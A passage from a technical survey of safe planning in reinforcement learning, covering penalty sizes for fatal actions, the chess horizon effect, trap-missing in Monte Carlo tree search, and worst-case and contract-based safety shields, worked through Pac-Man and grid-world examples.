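Discounting reduces the weight of a penalty that comes *H*\* steps later, so the penalty has to be larger by the same factor. The table's values are for rewards between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.99.

| Detection horizon *H*\* | Required *C* per step | Equivalent single payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 170 |
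| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

(The proof counts *H*\* from the fatal action, whereas the definition counts it from the irrecoverable state that follows. Correcting this adds one to the exponent and about 1% to the first term of the formula.)

The condition applies to an agent that considers the entire discounted future. A receding-horizon planner without a terminal reward counts only the penalties that fall within its *H* steps. If only one does, *C* has to be as large as the single penalty in the last column. If none do, no value of *C* is large enough.

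Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved more generally in *Safe Value Functions* that, in a system without randomness, there is always a finite penalty for failure under which the best policy avoids failure wherever possible and earns the most among safe policies. A larger penalty preserves this result but can make the policy harder to learn, because the agent explores less and the numerical problem becomes less stable.

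The later work by Massiani and colleagues covers entropy regularisation, a common technique that gives agents a bonus for varying their choices. Such an agent gives every action, including fatal ones, some probability, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. A large enough penalty makes the risk as small as the designer wants, and above a finite threshold the agent's most likely action is always safe.

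Random transitions cause more difficulty. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which a fatal action leads to harm within *H* steps with probability at least *q*′, while a safe action carries a risk below *p*. Their formula for *C* works only if *q*′γ<sup>*H*</sup> is greater than *p*, which contradicts their statement that *q*′ cannot exceed *p*. The underlying problem is that discounting can reverse the order of two risks. At γ = 0.99, an 11% risk of harm weighs less than a 9% risk that comes 20 steps earlier, and raising the penalty does not change which weighs more. The approach can work if the dangerous actions are much riskier than the safe ones.

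*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) avoids this reversal by not discounting. It covers tasks that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state, and gives a penalty that makes the agent minimise its probability of ending unsafely. The penalty is the range of the rewards times the longest expected duration of the task, divided by a measure of how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. If rewards span 1 point, the longest expected duration is 100 steps and the measure is 0.01, the penalty is 10,000. The duration and the measure are hard to calculate in a large problem, so the paper's algorithm estimates a penalty from the values it has learned so far. In a small grid world with a lava pit, where a random move replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time, larger penalties slowed learning.

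### What Thomas, Luo and Ma measured

Thomas and colleagues tested their penalty on four simulated robots that learn to run forwards, called Hopper, Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid. A violation meant falling over or, for Cheetah, touching the ground with its head. Each violation ended the attempt.

Their algorithm learns several models of the robot's movement from experience. It simulates short, *H*-step continuations from states the robot has visited, and uses them to train a policy and an estimate of long-term value. It sets *C* by the formula above, using the smallest and largest rewards observed so far. They compared it with four safe-learning methods that do not use a model of the robot, and with a version of their algorithm without the penalty. They ran each method five times.

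The new algorithm earned similar or higher rewards than the four other safe methods, with far fewer violations. The version without a penalty learned about as quickly but had more violations. In a separate test with fixed values of *C*, larger penalties led to substantially fewer violations but slower progress on the task.

They also tried both *H* = 5 and *H* = 10, and report only that 10 worked slightly better. This is weak evidence about receding-horizon planning, because *H* was the length of the simulated continuations used in training, and the learned value estimate could reflect harm beyond the last step. Too short a horizon would hurt a planner without such an estimate much more. They also did not know the detection horizon of any robot. Longer continuations are more likely to include the harm, but errors in the learned model accumulate with each step.

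The algorithm they tested also lacks the safety guarantee they proved. The guarantee requires a model that lists every possible next state and an agent that assumes the worst of them will occur. They averaged over the predictions instead, because assuming the worst made the agent too cautious to explore. The policy also used entropy regularisation, which Massiani and colleagues later showed leaves some risk at any finite penalty.

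### Pushing a loss out of view

A planner may also detect a danger and postpone it beyond the planning horizon without preventing it. Berliner (1973) named this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* and traced it to the interaction between the rule that stops the search and the formula that scores the final position.

Suppose a chess program searches three half-moves ahead and finds that its opponent is about to trap its bishop. If the program first gives up a pawn and the opponent takes it, the attack on the bishop comes after the last half-move of the search, so the program scores this line as saving the bishop and losing only a pawn. On its next turn the bishop is in danger again, and the program gives up something else. Early chess programs sometimes did this for five or six moves in a row, turning a winning position into a hopeless one.

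The effect can also make a program take a small gain immediately because a larger one lies beyond its search horizon.

Chess programs commonly continue the search past the normal limit until no captures are pending, which is called quiescence search. This removes the simplest errors, such as counting a captured rook when the opponent is about to take the queen in return. If the extra search considers only captures, it still misses a non-capturing move that traps a bishop. Extending the best line by another two half-moves shows whether a one-move threat has really gone away, but it can miss a threat that takes two moves.

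The seven-step plan in the blind alley has the same structure as the chess example. The agent circles once so that the exit falls on the eighth step, just outside the plan. This postponement is harmless because the agent can repeat it forever and earns a point each time. In the chess example, the player gives up material with each postponement and still suffers the loss.

### Dangers that sampling misses

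A horizon long enough to reach a danger does not protect the planner if it never examines the continuation that contains the danger. If an event has probability 0.01 in each rollout, the chance that it occurs in none of 100 independent rollouts is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 299 rollouts, and to 1% takes 459.

Estimating the probability of a dangerous event takes far more samples than observing it once. According to *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015), the relative error after *m* samples of an event with probability *p* is about 1/√(*mp*). For *p* = 0.01, the error is 100% after 100 samples and 10% after 10,000. The paper proposes importance sampling, in which the planner simulates the dangerous event more often than it would really happen and corrects for this in the calculation. This requires the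 designer to have some idea of which events are dangerous.

Tree search makes the shortage of simulations worse because it divides them among many branches. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) gives a formula for the number of visits needed to limit the average cost of the worst outcomes. For the worst 5% of outcomes, with costs between 0 and 1 per step, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 590,000 visits to every decision point in the tree, but deep points in a large tree receive only a few.

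Two-player games provide the clearest measurements of what MCTS misses. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) define a level-*k* search trap as a position in which the player's last move was a mistake that gives the opponent a guaranteed win in *k* moves. They found that such traps are common in chess. In 200 grandmaster games, the player could move into a shallow trap from roughly 12% of the positions reached after 47 half-moves. They considered such sudden losses very unlikely in Go, where territory across the whole board decides the winner.

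They then gave UCT as much search effort as an exhaustive search needs to find the trap. The values below range from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win), with one chess position at each level. The correct value of every trap move is −1.

| Trap level | UCT's value for its preferred move | UCT's value for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
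| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap move below its preferred move each time, but at levels 5 and 7 the difference was 0.01 or less. Ramanujan and colleagues then started the search inside the trap, so that every simulation passed through it. UCT soon detected the level-3 trap. For deeper traps its estimate generally stayed above −0.15, even with ten times the effort of the exhaustive search, although it detected the level-7 trap in some runs. In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its time on positions deeper than the forced loss, so the horizon was not too short. UCT followed promising lines far into the game without checking all the replies near the start.

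Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, constructed artificial games in which UCT makes worse decisions as its search grows. In these games, many or all of the wrong moves turn a win into a loss. This happens in chess too. In 40 to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than nine in ten alternatives to the best move changed the outcome. However, their formal proof assumes an extreme exploration constant. With a budget of 100 positions, it would have to be about 330, while Ramanujan and colleagues had used 0.4. The evidence for more ordinary settings comes from their experiments on the artificial games.

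The 2010 results describe UCT as it was then, and they did not turn out to limit MCTS in chess. As *Search-contempt* (2025) recounts, AlphaZero mastered the game in 2017 by combining MCTS with a neural network trained on tens of millions of games against itself. A good learned evaluation can help the search detect many traps before it has examined every reply. But AlphaZero's strength shows only that it avoided enough traps to win, and it may still have missed some.

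*A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes programs that add a small exhaustive search to MCTS. They check every move and reply for a few steps and use sampling to look further ahead. These hybrids outperformed standard MCTS in games such as Connect-4 and Breakthrough, where shallow traps are common. The exhaustive search detects a forced loss only if the loss occurs within those few steps.

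## Random, hostile and unknown agents

In the blind alley, the planner could use the probability that the ghost had blocked the exit. Planners among real agents rarely have such a probability, so they have to assume something about how the others move. Any guarantee they give depends on that assumption being correct.

### Four assumptions in one corridor

Pac-Man is in the middle of a corridor three cells long, with a ghost on the junction at each end. Each ghost has three legal moves, one into the corridor and two away along other passages. Pac-Man has to keep moving, so he steps left or right, and then the ghosts move. If the ghost on his side enters the corridor, it catches him. If it turns away, it cannot reverse, so Pac-Man leaves through the empty junction on his next step.

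Let *b* be the ghosts' combined move, and *s*′ the state that results when Pac-Man takes action *a* in state *s* and the ghosts then move *b*. *S*<sub>n</sub>(*s*) is the highest probability of avoiding harm for *n* steps that Pac-Man can guarantee from state *s*. It is 0 in a forbidden state, and *S*<sub>0</sub> is 1 in every other state. For longer horizons, the rule for computing *S*<sub>n</sub> depends on the assumption about the ghosts.

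If the ghosts follow a known random policy, each move has a fixed probability μ(*b* | *s*) that does not depend on what Pac-Man does. The problem is then an MDP, and the rule takes an average:

*S*<sub>n+1</sub>(*s*) = max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>b</sub> μ(*b* | *s*) · *S*<sub>n</sub>(*s*′)

When both ghosts choose uniformly among their three moves, Pac-Man escapes with probability 2/3 whichever way he goes.

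The ghosts may also follow a known policy that reacts to Pac-Man, such as pursuit. The probability becomes μ(*b* | *s*, *a*), but the problem is still an MDP because fixing the opponent's policy always turns a game into one, as Chang and Marcus point out. Suppose the left ghost wanders while the right one, like the pursuers described earlier, wanders only 10% of the time. Going right now leads to contact with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.93, while going left still carries a risk of 1/3. A planner that modeled both ghosts as wandering would assign a risk of 1/3 to each direction.

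A more cautious planner treats the ghosts as opponents free to make any possible move. This is a two-player game, and the average becomes a minimum:

*S*<sub>n+1</sub>(*s*) = max<sub>a</sub> min<sub>b</sub> *S*<sub>n</sub>(*s*′)

If the ghosts are assumed to be hostile, neither direction is safe, because the ghost on each side can always enter. This assumption requires no probabilities, only a complete list of the moves each ghost can make. A guarantee based on it fails if a ghost makes a move not on the list, such as reversing.

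Finally, the planner may have estimated the ghosts' policy from data. An interval MDP gives each probability a range instead of a single value. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* credits the idea to a 2000 paper by Givan, Leach and Dean. The planner assumes the worst probabilities that the ranges allow, provided they add up to 1:

*S*<sub>n+1</sub>(*s*) = max<sub>a</sub> min<sub>μ in the ranges</sub> Σ<sub>b</sub> μ(*b* | *s*, *a*) · *S*<sub>n</sub>(*s*′)

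This reduces to the free opponent when every range runs from 0 to 1, and to the known policy when every range is a single point.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) calculates the ranges from recorded moves. After *N* observations of an action in a state, the margin on either side of the estimate is √(ln(2/δ) / (2*N*)), where δ is the accepted chance that the range misses the true value. Suppose the left ghost entered the corridor on 10 of 100 recorded visits to its junction, and the right ghost on 150 of 1,000. With δ = 0.05 for each, the probability of entering ranges from 0 to 0.24 for the left ghost and from 0.11 to 0.19 for the right.

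| Assumption | Risk of going left | Risk of going right |
|---|---|---|
| Both ghosts wander | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Left wanders, right pursues | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Both are free opponents | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated from the records | 0 to 0.24 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

A shield set to a maximum risk of 0.2 would block the move left and allow the move right, although the left ghost entered less often. With 1,000 observations at the same rate, the upper limit for the left move would fall to 0.14 and the shield would allow both moves.

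Larger models need more data for the same precision, because Galesloot and colleagues divide the accepted chance of error among all the transitions. Their Pac-Man test, a small maze with two wandering ghosts, has about 118,000 states and four actions, and therefore at least 472,000 transitions. The same precision then takes more than four times as many observations of each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ for the whole model, the shield allows only actions that meet the safety threshold. This result assumes that the designer already knows which moves are possible and that the ghosts' probabilities do not change after the data is recorded.

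### How many steps a promise can cover

Now suppose the corridor is 21 cells long, so Pac-Man starts eleven steps from either junction. Free opponents can enter at once and close in on him. He can avoid them for at most ten steps, by moving back and forth near the middle. A worst-case check therefore accepts both directions if it covers ten steps or fewer, and rejects both if it covers more. With wandering ghosts, the risk over eleven steps is only 1/9, the probability that both enter on their first move.

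Searching the whole game takes a lot of computation. A simpler worst-case method is to avoid, at each future step, every position that another agent could have reached by that step. In open space, an agent that can stand still or step to any of four neighbouring cells has 2*t*² + 2*t* + 1 possible positions after *t* steps. This gives 5 cells after one step, 25 after three and 221 after ten, which is more than the 189 cells in the 9-by-21 Pac-Man grid. Pac-Man may therefore have no allowed positions left within a few steps. The method is more cautious than the game requires, because it ignores Pac-Man's chance to watch the ghosts and respond.

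Errors in a learned model compound with each predicted step. Suppose the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most ε, summed over all states. Lobel and Parr (2024) proved in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the true and predicted distributions then overlap by at least (1 − ε/2)<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* steps under the same policy, because each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the remaining overlap.

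This makes strict safety limits hard to guarantee. If ε is 0.01, the model misplaces at most 0.5% of the probability at each step. Even if it predicts no collisions, the true risk could reach 4.9% over ten steps. Guaranteeing a risk below 1% would limit the planner to a horizon of two steps.

Lobel and Parr also derived the largest possible error in a policy's estimated value. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and a correctly known reward function, it is about 83 points out of a possible 100. The older bound, the simulation lemma, gives an impossible 495 points because it allows the total misplaced probability to exceed 1. The new bound cannot be improved, since there is an example that attains it. In that example, one model has a 5% chance per step of falling into a worthless state with no way out, and the other has none. A learned model that overlooks a fatal accident makes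 this kind of error.

Models that predict positions directly have a similar problem, because their errors can grow with each step. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the standard bound. If each one-step prediction is off by at most *e*, the error after *K* steps is at most *e*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*<sup>*K*−1</sup>), where *L* is the largest factor by which one step of the model can multiply the difference between two starting points. For *L* = 1.2, the bound is about 26*e* after ten steps and nearly 1,200*e* after thirty. For *L* = 0.8, it never exceeds 5*e*.

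*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several ways to reduce these errors, including groups of models whose disagreement indicates uncertainty, shorter simulations, and regular correction from new observations. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that long simulations become workable with 100 models instead of the usual five or so, and with a normalisation step inside each network. With this normalisation, the predicted state's distance from its starting point grows at most linearly with the number of steps, but a prediction within that limit can still miss a collision.

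An interval MDP accounts for the compounding, so its guarantee remains valid but becomes weaker. Suppose Pac-Man has to pass five junctions like the one on the left, where the estimated risk is 0.10 and the upper limit is 0.24. His estimated chance of getting through is 59%, but the shield can guarantee only 26%.

### Receding horizons in Markov games

If the other agents are opponents, the planner can solve an *H*-step game at each step instead of an *H*-step MDP. Chang and Marcus analysed this method in a 2001 report, later published in a journal as *Two-person zero-sum Markov games* (2003). In their game, one player tries to minimise a cost, the other tries to maximise it, and both choose at the same time.

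An agent may need to act randomly when it and its opponent choose simultaneously. Suppose a single ghost could block either end of the short corridor, but not both. If it moved after Pac-Man, it would always catch him. If they chose at the same time, Pac-Man could escape half the time by picking an end at random, but the ghost would catch him if his choice were predictable. The planner therefore has to find the best probabilities for its actions at every state it considers. Randomising does not help when there is a ghost at each end.

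The bound described earlier, which was 101 times the ordinary one at γ = 0.99, applies when both players plan *H* steps ahead. Chang and Marcus also proved a better bound for a planner facing an opponent that plays its equilibrium policy, meaning its best policy for the infinite game. If costs lie between −*C* and *C*, the planner's excess cost over the value of the game is at most

γ<sup>*H*</sup> · 2*C* / (1 − γ)

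This equals the bound for an ordinary MDP, since 2*C* is the range of the costs. The proof also works for any other opponent policy, so the opponent cannot do more damage by exploiting the planner's short horizon.

The better bound requires a pessimistic terminal cost. For example, the planner can assume that it will incur the maximum cost at every step after *H*. Planning one step further then replaces an assumed worst case with a calculated one, so the estimated cost cannot rise. As in the earlier proof for MDPs, replanning therefore never raises the estimate, and the actual expected cost never exceeds the first plan's estimate, whatever the opponent does. A terminal cost of zero, as in the blind alley, does not generally have this property.

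As in the MDP case, a policy with a small excess cost can still cause harm. The *H*-step game may also be too large to solve, so Chang and Marcus suggest guessing the opponent's policy, which turns the game into an MDP, and using simulation to improve on a simple policy of one's own. The improvement is guaranteed only if the guess is right.

According to *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023), a simple method of computing policies for zero-sum Markov games can fail to converge, but converges if both players look several steps ahead in each round of policy improvement. *Finite-horizon Approximations and Episodic Equilibrium for Stochastic Games* (2023) covers games in which each player has its own reward. It divides an endless game into episodes of fixed length, and the resulting error shrinks geometrically as the episodes get longer.

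### A patrol treated as a free opponent

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a worst-case shield in MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. An agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a second actor, which followed a fixed patrol route. The shield ignored the route and treated the second actor as an opponent that could choose its own moves. For each action, the shield calculated the agent's risk of ever being caught, assuming the agent acted as safely as possible afterwards, and allowed only actions with zero risk.

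The agent received 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 point when caught, and lost 0.01 points per step. Over five training runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the patroller. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and it kept getting caught throughout training.

The agent evidently performed well enough on this map under worst-case caution, but the experiment does not show how much performance that caution sacrificed. Measuring this would require a comparison with a shield given the patrol route. The map must also have let the agent avoid an opponent indefinitely, however the opponent moved. Where no action meets the threshold, this shield allows the actions with the lowest risk. In the short corridor, both directions have a worst-case risk of 1, so the shield would allow both, even if only one of the ghosts was actually pursuing the agent.

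### Agents that keep to an agreement

If the left ghost in the short corridor were committed to staying out, Pac-Man could safely go left whatever the right ghost did. Designers can build such commitments into robots in the same warehouse or cars from the same manufacturer, because they control all of them.

An early example is *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019), a shield for a group of robots. Each robot has a learned policy and a backup policy of braking as hard as possible. Before every step, the shield simulates one step of the learned policies followed by braking, and checks that all the robots would stop without a collision. If one would not, the shield makes that robot brake now and checks again, since a braking robot may block another. If no combination passes, all the robots brake, which the check at the previous step showed to be safe.

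The shield keeps the group safe indefinitely if the robots start in a suitable state, it controls every robot, and their movements are predictable and exactly known. In simulations with four robots and four obstacles, robots using only their learned policies avoided collisions in less than half of cases. Shielded robots had no collisions in any of the 500 runs of each set-up. In groups of three, shielded robots reached their goals almost as often as unshielded ones, but in groups of four they did so much less often. A simpler shield that made every robot brake whenever one was in danger performed far worse, often by a factor of ten.

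*MAMPS* needs a central controller. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) instead gives each agent its own shield and lets it rely on the other agents' promises. In the paper's smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination of two 1s is unsafe. If each shield has to guard against anything the other agent might do, neither agent may choose 1. If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1.

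Each agent's promise may depend on the others keeping theirs. Adalat and colleagues avoid circular reasoning by checking the whole contract at once. The promises together must imply the safety rule. The algorithm then starts with all states and repeatedly removes those that fail either of two tests. A state must not violate any promise, and it must be possible to give each agent a set of permitted actions so that every combination of their choices leads to a remaining state. If the initial state is never removed, the agents can choose independently from their permitted actions and stay safe forever.

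In one of the six test problems, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal, so it can enter a doorway only if the other two have promised to stay on their plates. In three of the six problems, including this one, no set of individual shields could enforce the chosen safety rule regardless of what teammates did. Where such shields did exist, teams using contracts earned more reward and came close to the performance of a centrally controlled team. The guarantee does not hold if an agent breaks its promise, and it does not cover pedestrians or ghosts, which make no promises.

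Agents also need enough information to apply the agreement. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) tested shields for agents that cannot communicate and see only nearby cells. The agents chose randomly among the actions their shields allowed, on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles. Two agents collided if they occupied the same cell.

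| Agents | Cells visible in each direction | Shield | Collision | No safe action found | All reached targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 0 | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | None | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

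Both shields prevented every collision, but the cautious one did so largely by keeping agents in place. The permissive one worked well when the agents could see two cells away, but with less information it often found no action that was certain to be safe. A fixed schedule can partly make up for what agents cannot see. In a separate example, Yang and Yoshida specified a safe sequence of positions for two agents that could see nothing around them, and both reached their targets without colliding.

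## Guaranteeing safety for fewer steps than are planned

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues planned ten steps ahead in Pac-Man but guaranteed safety for only three, however the opponents moved, because each further step of the guarantee takes much more computation. Even if such a guarantee holds every time, it can fail to protect the agent, either because the danger lies just past the last guaranteed step or because no action can be guaranteed safe for that many steps.

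### A reply to every move

Suppose Pac-Man is considering an action *a*<sub>0</sub>. The three-step guarantee holds if he has a safe reply to anything the ghosts may do next, then a safe reply to anything they may do after that, and they still cannot reach him on the third step. With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", the condition reads:

∀*s*<sub>1</sub> ∃*a*<sub>1</sub> ∀*s*<sub>2</sub> ∃*a*<sub>2</sub> ∀*s*<sub>3</sub> : none of *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, *s*<sub>3</sub> is harmful

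Here *s*<sub>1</sub> ranges over the states that can follow *a*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> over those that can follow *a*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. Each further step adds one "there is" and one "for every". The condition is the free-opponent rule for *S*<sub>n</sub> in logical form, with "for every" replacing the minimum and "there is" replacing the maximum.

The order of the quantifiers lets Pac-Man choose *a*<sub>1</sub> after seeing *s*<sub>1</sub>, so he needs a policy rather than a fixed route. Finding one sequence of moves that ends well is also not enough. In an example from Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, Pac-Man goes left while a nearby ghost goes up. That sequence is harmless, but going left fails the check because the ghost could have made a different move and caught him.

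They test the condition by writing the next few steps of the game as a Boolean formula. Each variable is true or false and might stand for a statement such as "Pac-Man is in this cell at step 2". Some parts of the formula encode the rules, such as where Pac-Man ends up if he goes left from a given cell, and others rule out his sharing a cell with a ghost. An ordinary satisfiability (SAT) solver can look for values that make the formula true, which amounts to finding one game in which no ghost catches Pac-Man. A solver for quantified Boolean formulas (QBF) also handles the alternation of ∀ and ∃, so it can decide whether the guarantee holds.

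### Pruning the search tree

In its selection phase, the tree search uses the QBF solver to check Pac-Man's actions at each node. It discards those that fail and applies the usual UCT score to the rest. The ghosts' moves and their probabilities stay the same, so the expected reward of every remaining policy does too.

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues also replaced rollouts of random actions with random samples from the continuations in which Pac-Man meets no ghost before the ten-step plan ends. This condition is much weaker than the guarantee, since it requires only that the ghosts *could* move in a way that leaves him unharmed. The estimates are optimistic because they leave out the games he loses. But these safe rollouts cover the whole planning horizon, and generating them requires only a SAT-based sampling tool.

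They proved that the search still converges under both changes, at the same rate as plain tree search, though the proof relies on the same flawed 2006 argument. The bias in the rollouts disappears in the limit because a rollout supplies only the first estimate for a new point in the tree, and later visits outweigh it.

The theorem requires that, from every state, the actions left after pruning include an optimal *H*-step plan. Chakraborty's thesis separates pruning from the safety check. For any pruning rule that keeps an optimal plan, the best plan in the pruned tree has the same value as the best plan in the full tree, and its first action is also optimal in the full tree.

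The premise holds if the penalty for harm is so large that any action with an unavoidable risk is worse on average than every safe action. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues point out that a designer can set such a penalty, but they do not show that the game's 500 points are enough. If Pac-Man loses only when four ghosts each make one particular move out of three, the probability of losing is 1/81 and the average penalty is about 6 points, less than he earns from a single pill.

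### Why *h* stays small

The formula for *h* = 3 switches between ∀ and ∃ four times, and the one for *h* = 10 would switch eighteen times. *Evaluating QBF Solvers* (2017) explains that each switch moves the general problem up one level in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that computer scientists believe get harder at every level. It also found that most formulas in the main benchmark collection switched no more than twice, so solver developers had less experience with formulas that switch this often.

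*Positional Games and QBF* (2020) shows how quickly solving time can grow with the number of moves. It uses QBF solvers on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In one position, a solver needed 0.1 seconds to prove that Black could win within 5 moves, but two hours to prove that Black could win within 13. On average, each extra move multiplied the time by about four. Formulas for 5 and 13 alternating moves have the same structure as safety checks with *h* = 3 and *h* = 7. The times for Pac-Man would be different, but the search has to run the check many times per move. A tree of 100 points with four actions each can require up to 400 checks.

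A short safety horizon also makes each formula smaller. Pac-Man and a ghost each move one cell per step, so the distance between them shrinks by at most two cells per step. A ghost more than 2*h* cells away along the corridors cannot reach him within *h* steps, so the formula can leave it out. At *h* = 3, this removes every ghost more than six cells away, but at *h* = 10 it would remove only those more than 20 cells away, which are few on a grid 21 cells wide. Four ghosts can make up to 81<sup>3</sup> (about 530,000) different sequences of joint moves in three steps, while a single ghost can make only 27.

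The formula can also leave out the food pills, because they do not affect where the ghosts can go. This reduces the number of states on the small grid from about 10<sup>16</sup> to about 10<sup>7</sup>, according to *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* by Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023).

### Safe sets shrink as *h* grows

Let *W*<sub>h</sub> be the set of states from which the agent can force safety for *h* steps, that is, the states where *S*<sub>h</sub> = 1 under the free-opponent rule. An action passes the *h*-step check if every state it may lead to is in *W*<sub>h−1</sub>.

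These sets can only shrink as *h* grows, because a policy that keeps the agent safe for *h* + 1 steps also keeps it safe for *h*. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) describes how to compute them from the opponent's side, by starting with the harmful states and repeatedly adding those from which the opponent can force harm within one more step. In a finite game, this stops after a finite number of rounds. If *W*<sub>h+1</sub> equals *W*<sub>h</sub>, all later sets are the same, and an agent in that set can stay safe forever.

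A safety horizon is therefore long enough once *W*<sub>h−1</sub> = *W*<sub>h</sub>. Every action that passes the check then leads to a state with another action that passes. In the simplest case, *h* = 1 is enough, because every harmless state has an action that cannot lead to harm on the next step. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man facing one ghost in a maze without dead ends. Several ghosts can trap him from both sides, so there may be no policy that keeps him safe for ever.

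If the states are few enough to list, a computer can compute the final set in advance, in time polynomial in the size of the game. The agent then only has to look up whether an action leads out of the set. Pranger and Könighofer's software computes its shields this way. By Chakraborty and colleagues' figures, the small Pac-Man grid would also have been small enough, since model-checking programs can typically handle up to 10<sup>8</sup> states. Their own method covers only what can follow the current position, so it also works in games too large to list.

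Chakraborty's thesis uses a precomputed set of safe choices to schedule jobs on a processor. "Hard" tasks must always meet their deadlines, while late "soft" tasks incur a cost. A solver first found all the choices after which the scheduler could still meet every future hard deadline, so the guarantee had no time limit. Tree search with a horizon of 30 steps then selected from these choices. In all eight test systems with hard tasks, this search had a lower average cost than one that considered every choice and relied on a high penalty for missing a hard deadline. In the largest system, with four hard and twelve soft tasks, the average cost was 1.2 with the restricted search and 2.1 with the unrestricted one.

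### The blind alley at every safety horizon

An agent that enters the blind alley cannot turn back, and harm may occur on the seventh step. Each step added to *h* removes one position from the safe set.

| *h* | States from which the agent can force *h* safe steps | Where the *h*-step check first fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Junction, 1 to 5 steps in | 6 steps in |
| 2 | Junction, 1 to 4 steps in | 5 steps in |
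| 3 | Junction, 1 to 3 steps in | 4 steps in |
| 4 | Junction, 1 or 2 steps in | 3 steps in |
| 5 | Junction, 1 step in | 2 steps in |
| 6 | Junction | 1 step in |
| 7 or more | Junction | At the junction, before entry |

With *h* = 3, the agent enters without warning and passes the check at each of the next three positions. Four steps in, the check fails for the only available action, so the warning is correct but comes too late. No safety horizon of six steps or fewer changes the agent's behaviour, although every guarantee it gives is true.

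With *h* = 7, the check blocks entry to the alley. Suppose *q* = 0.01 and the planner looks ten steps ahead. Without a check, the best plan is to enter at once, which is worth 16.94 points. The best plan that passes the check is four circuits of the loop followed by six steps in the alley. It is worth 16 points, so the guarantee lowers the planned value by 0.94 points. This plan passes because a check inside the search tree covers only the steps left in the plan, and the exit lies one step beyond them. The agent never actually enters the alley, because it replans after every circuit and the check blocks entry again. If every check covered seven full steps, even past the end of the plan, the best plan would be to stay in the loop, which is worth 10 points, but the agent would behave in the same way.

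This example violates the premise of the convergence theorem because the check removes the optimal ten-step plan, which takes a 1% risk. The search therefore converges on 16 points instead of 16.94, however long it runs. A larger penalty can restore the premise. For *H* = 10, the penalty must exceed 2/*q* − 6 points, where *q* is the probability that the ghost blocks the exit. This is 194 points for *q* = 0.01 but about 2 million for a probability of one in a million.

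Whether the lost 0.94 points matter depends on *q*. At *q* = 0.01, the agent is better off in the long run if it stays out, so the check corrects the short-sighted planner's mistake. At one in a million, the guarantee loses the agent about 5,000 points over 7,000 steps. An agent that always enters the alley makes 1,000 trips in that time and earns about 12,000 points, with a 0.1% chance of harm, while an agent that passes the seven-step check earns 7,000.

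### When no action passes

If no action passes the check, the system of Busatto-Gaston and colleagues lets the search consider every action. This happens more often with a longer safety horizon, because the safe sets shrink as *h* grows. A longer horizon can therefore give less protection than a shorter one.

Suppose a ghost stands on the junction at each end of the 21-cell corridor, and Pac-Man is two steps from the left junction. If he goes left, the left ghost may enter and catch him at once, which a wandering ghost does with probability 1/3. If he goes right, he is guaranteed nine safe steps, and the ghosts can catch him on the tenth only if both enter immediately. For any *h* from 1 to 9, the check blocks left and allows right. At *h* = 10, neither direction passes, so the system allows both. A search that estimates the risks well will still go right, but the guarantee was meant to protect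 Pac-Man when those estimates are wrong.

The system can also give up a guarantee that still holds. Suppose an action passes the three-step check, but after the ghosts' next move no action passes. Pac-Man still has a policy that is certain to keep him safe for the two remaining steps of the old guarantee, but the system ignores it because it only checks for three-step safety.

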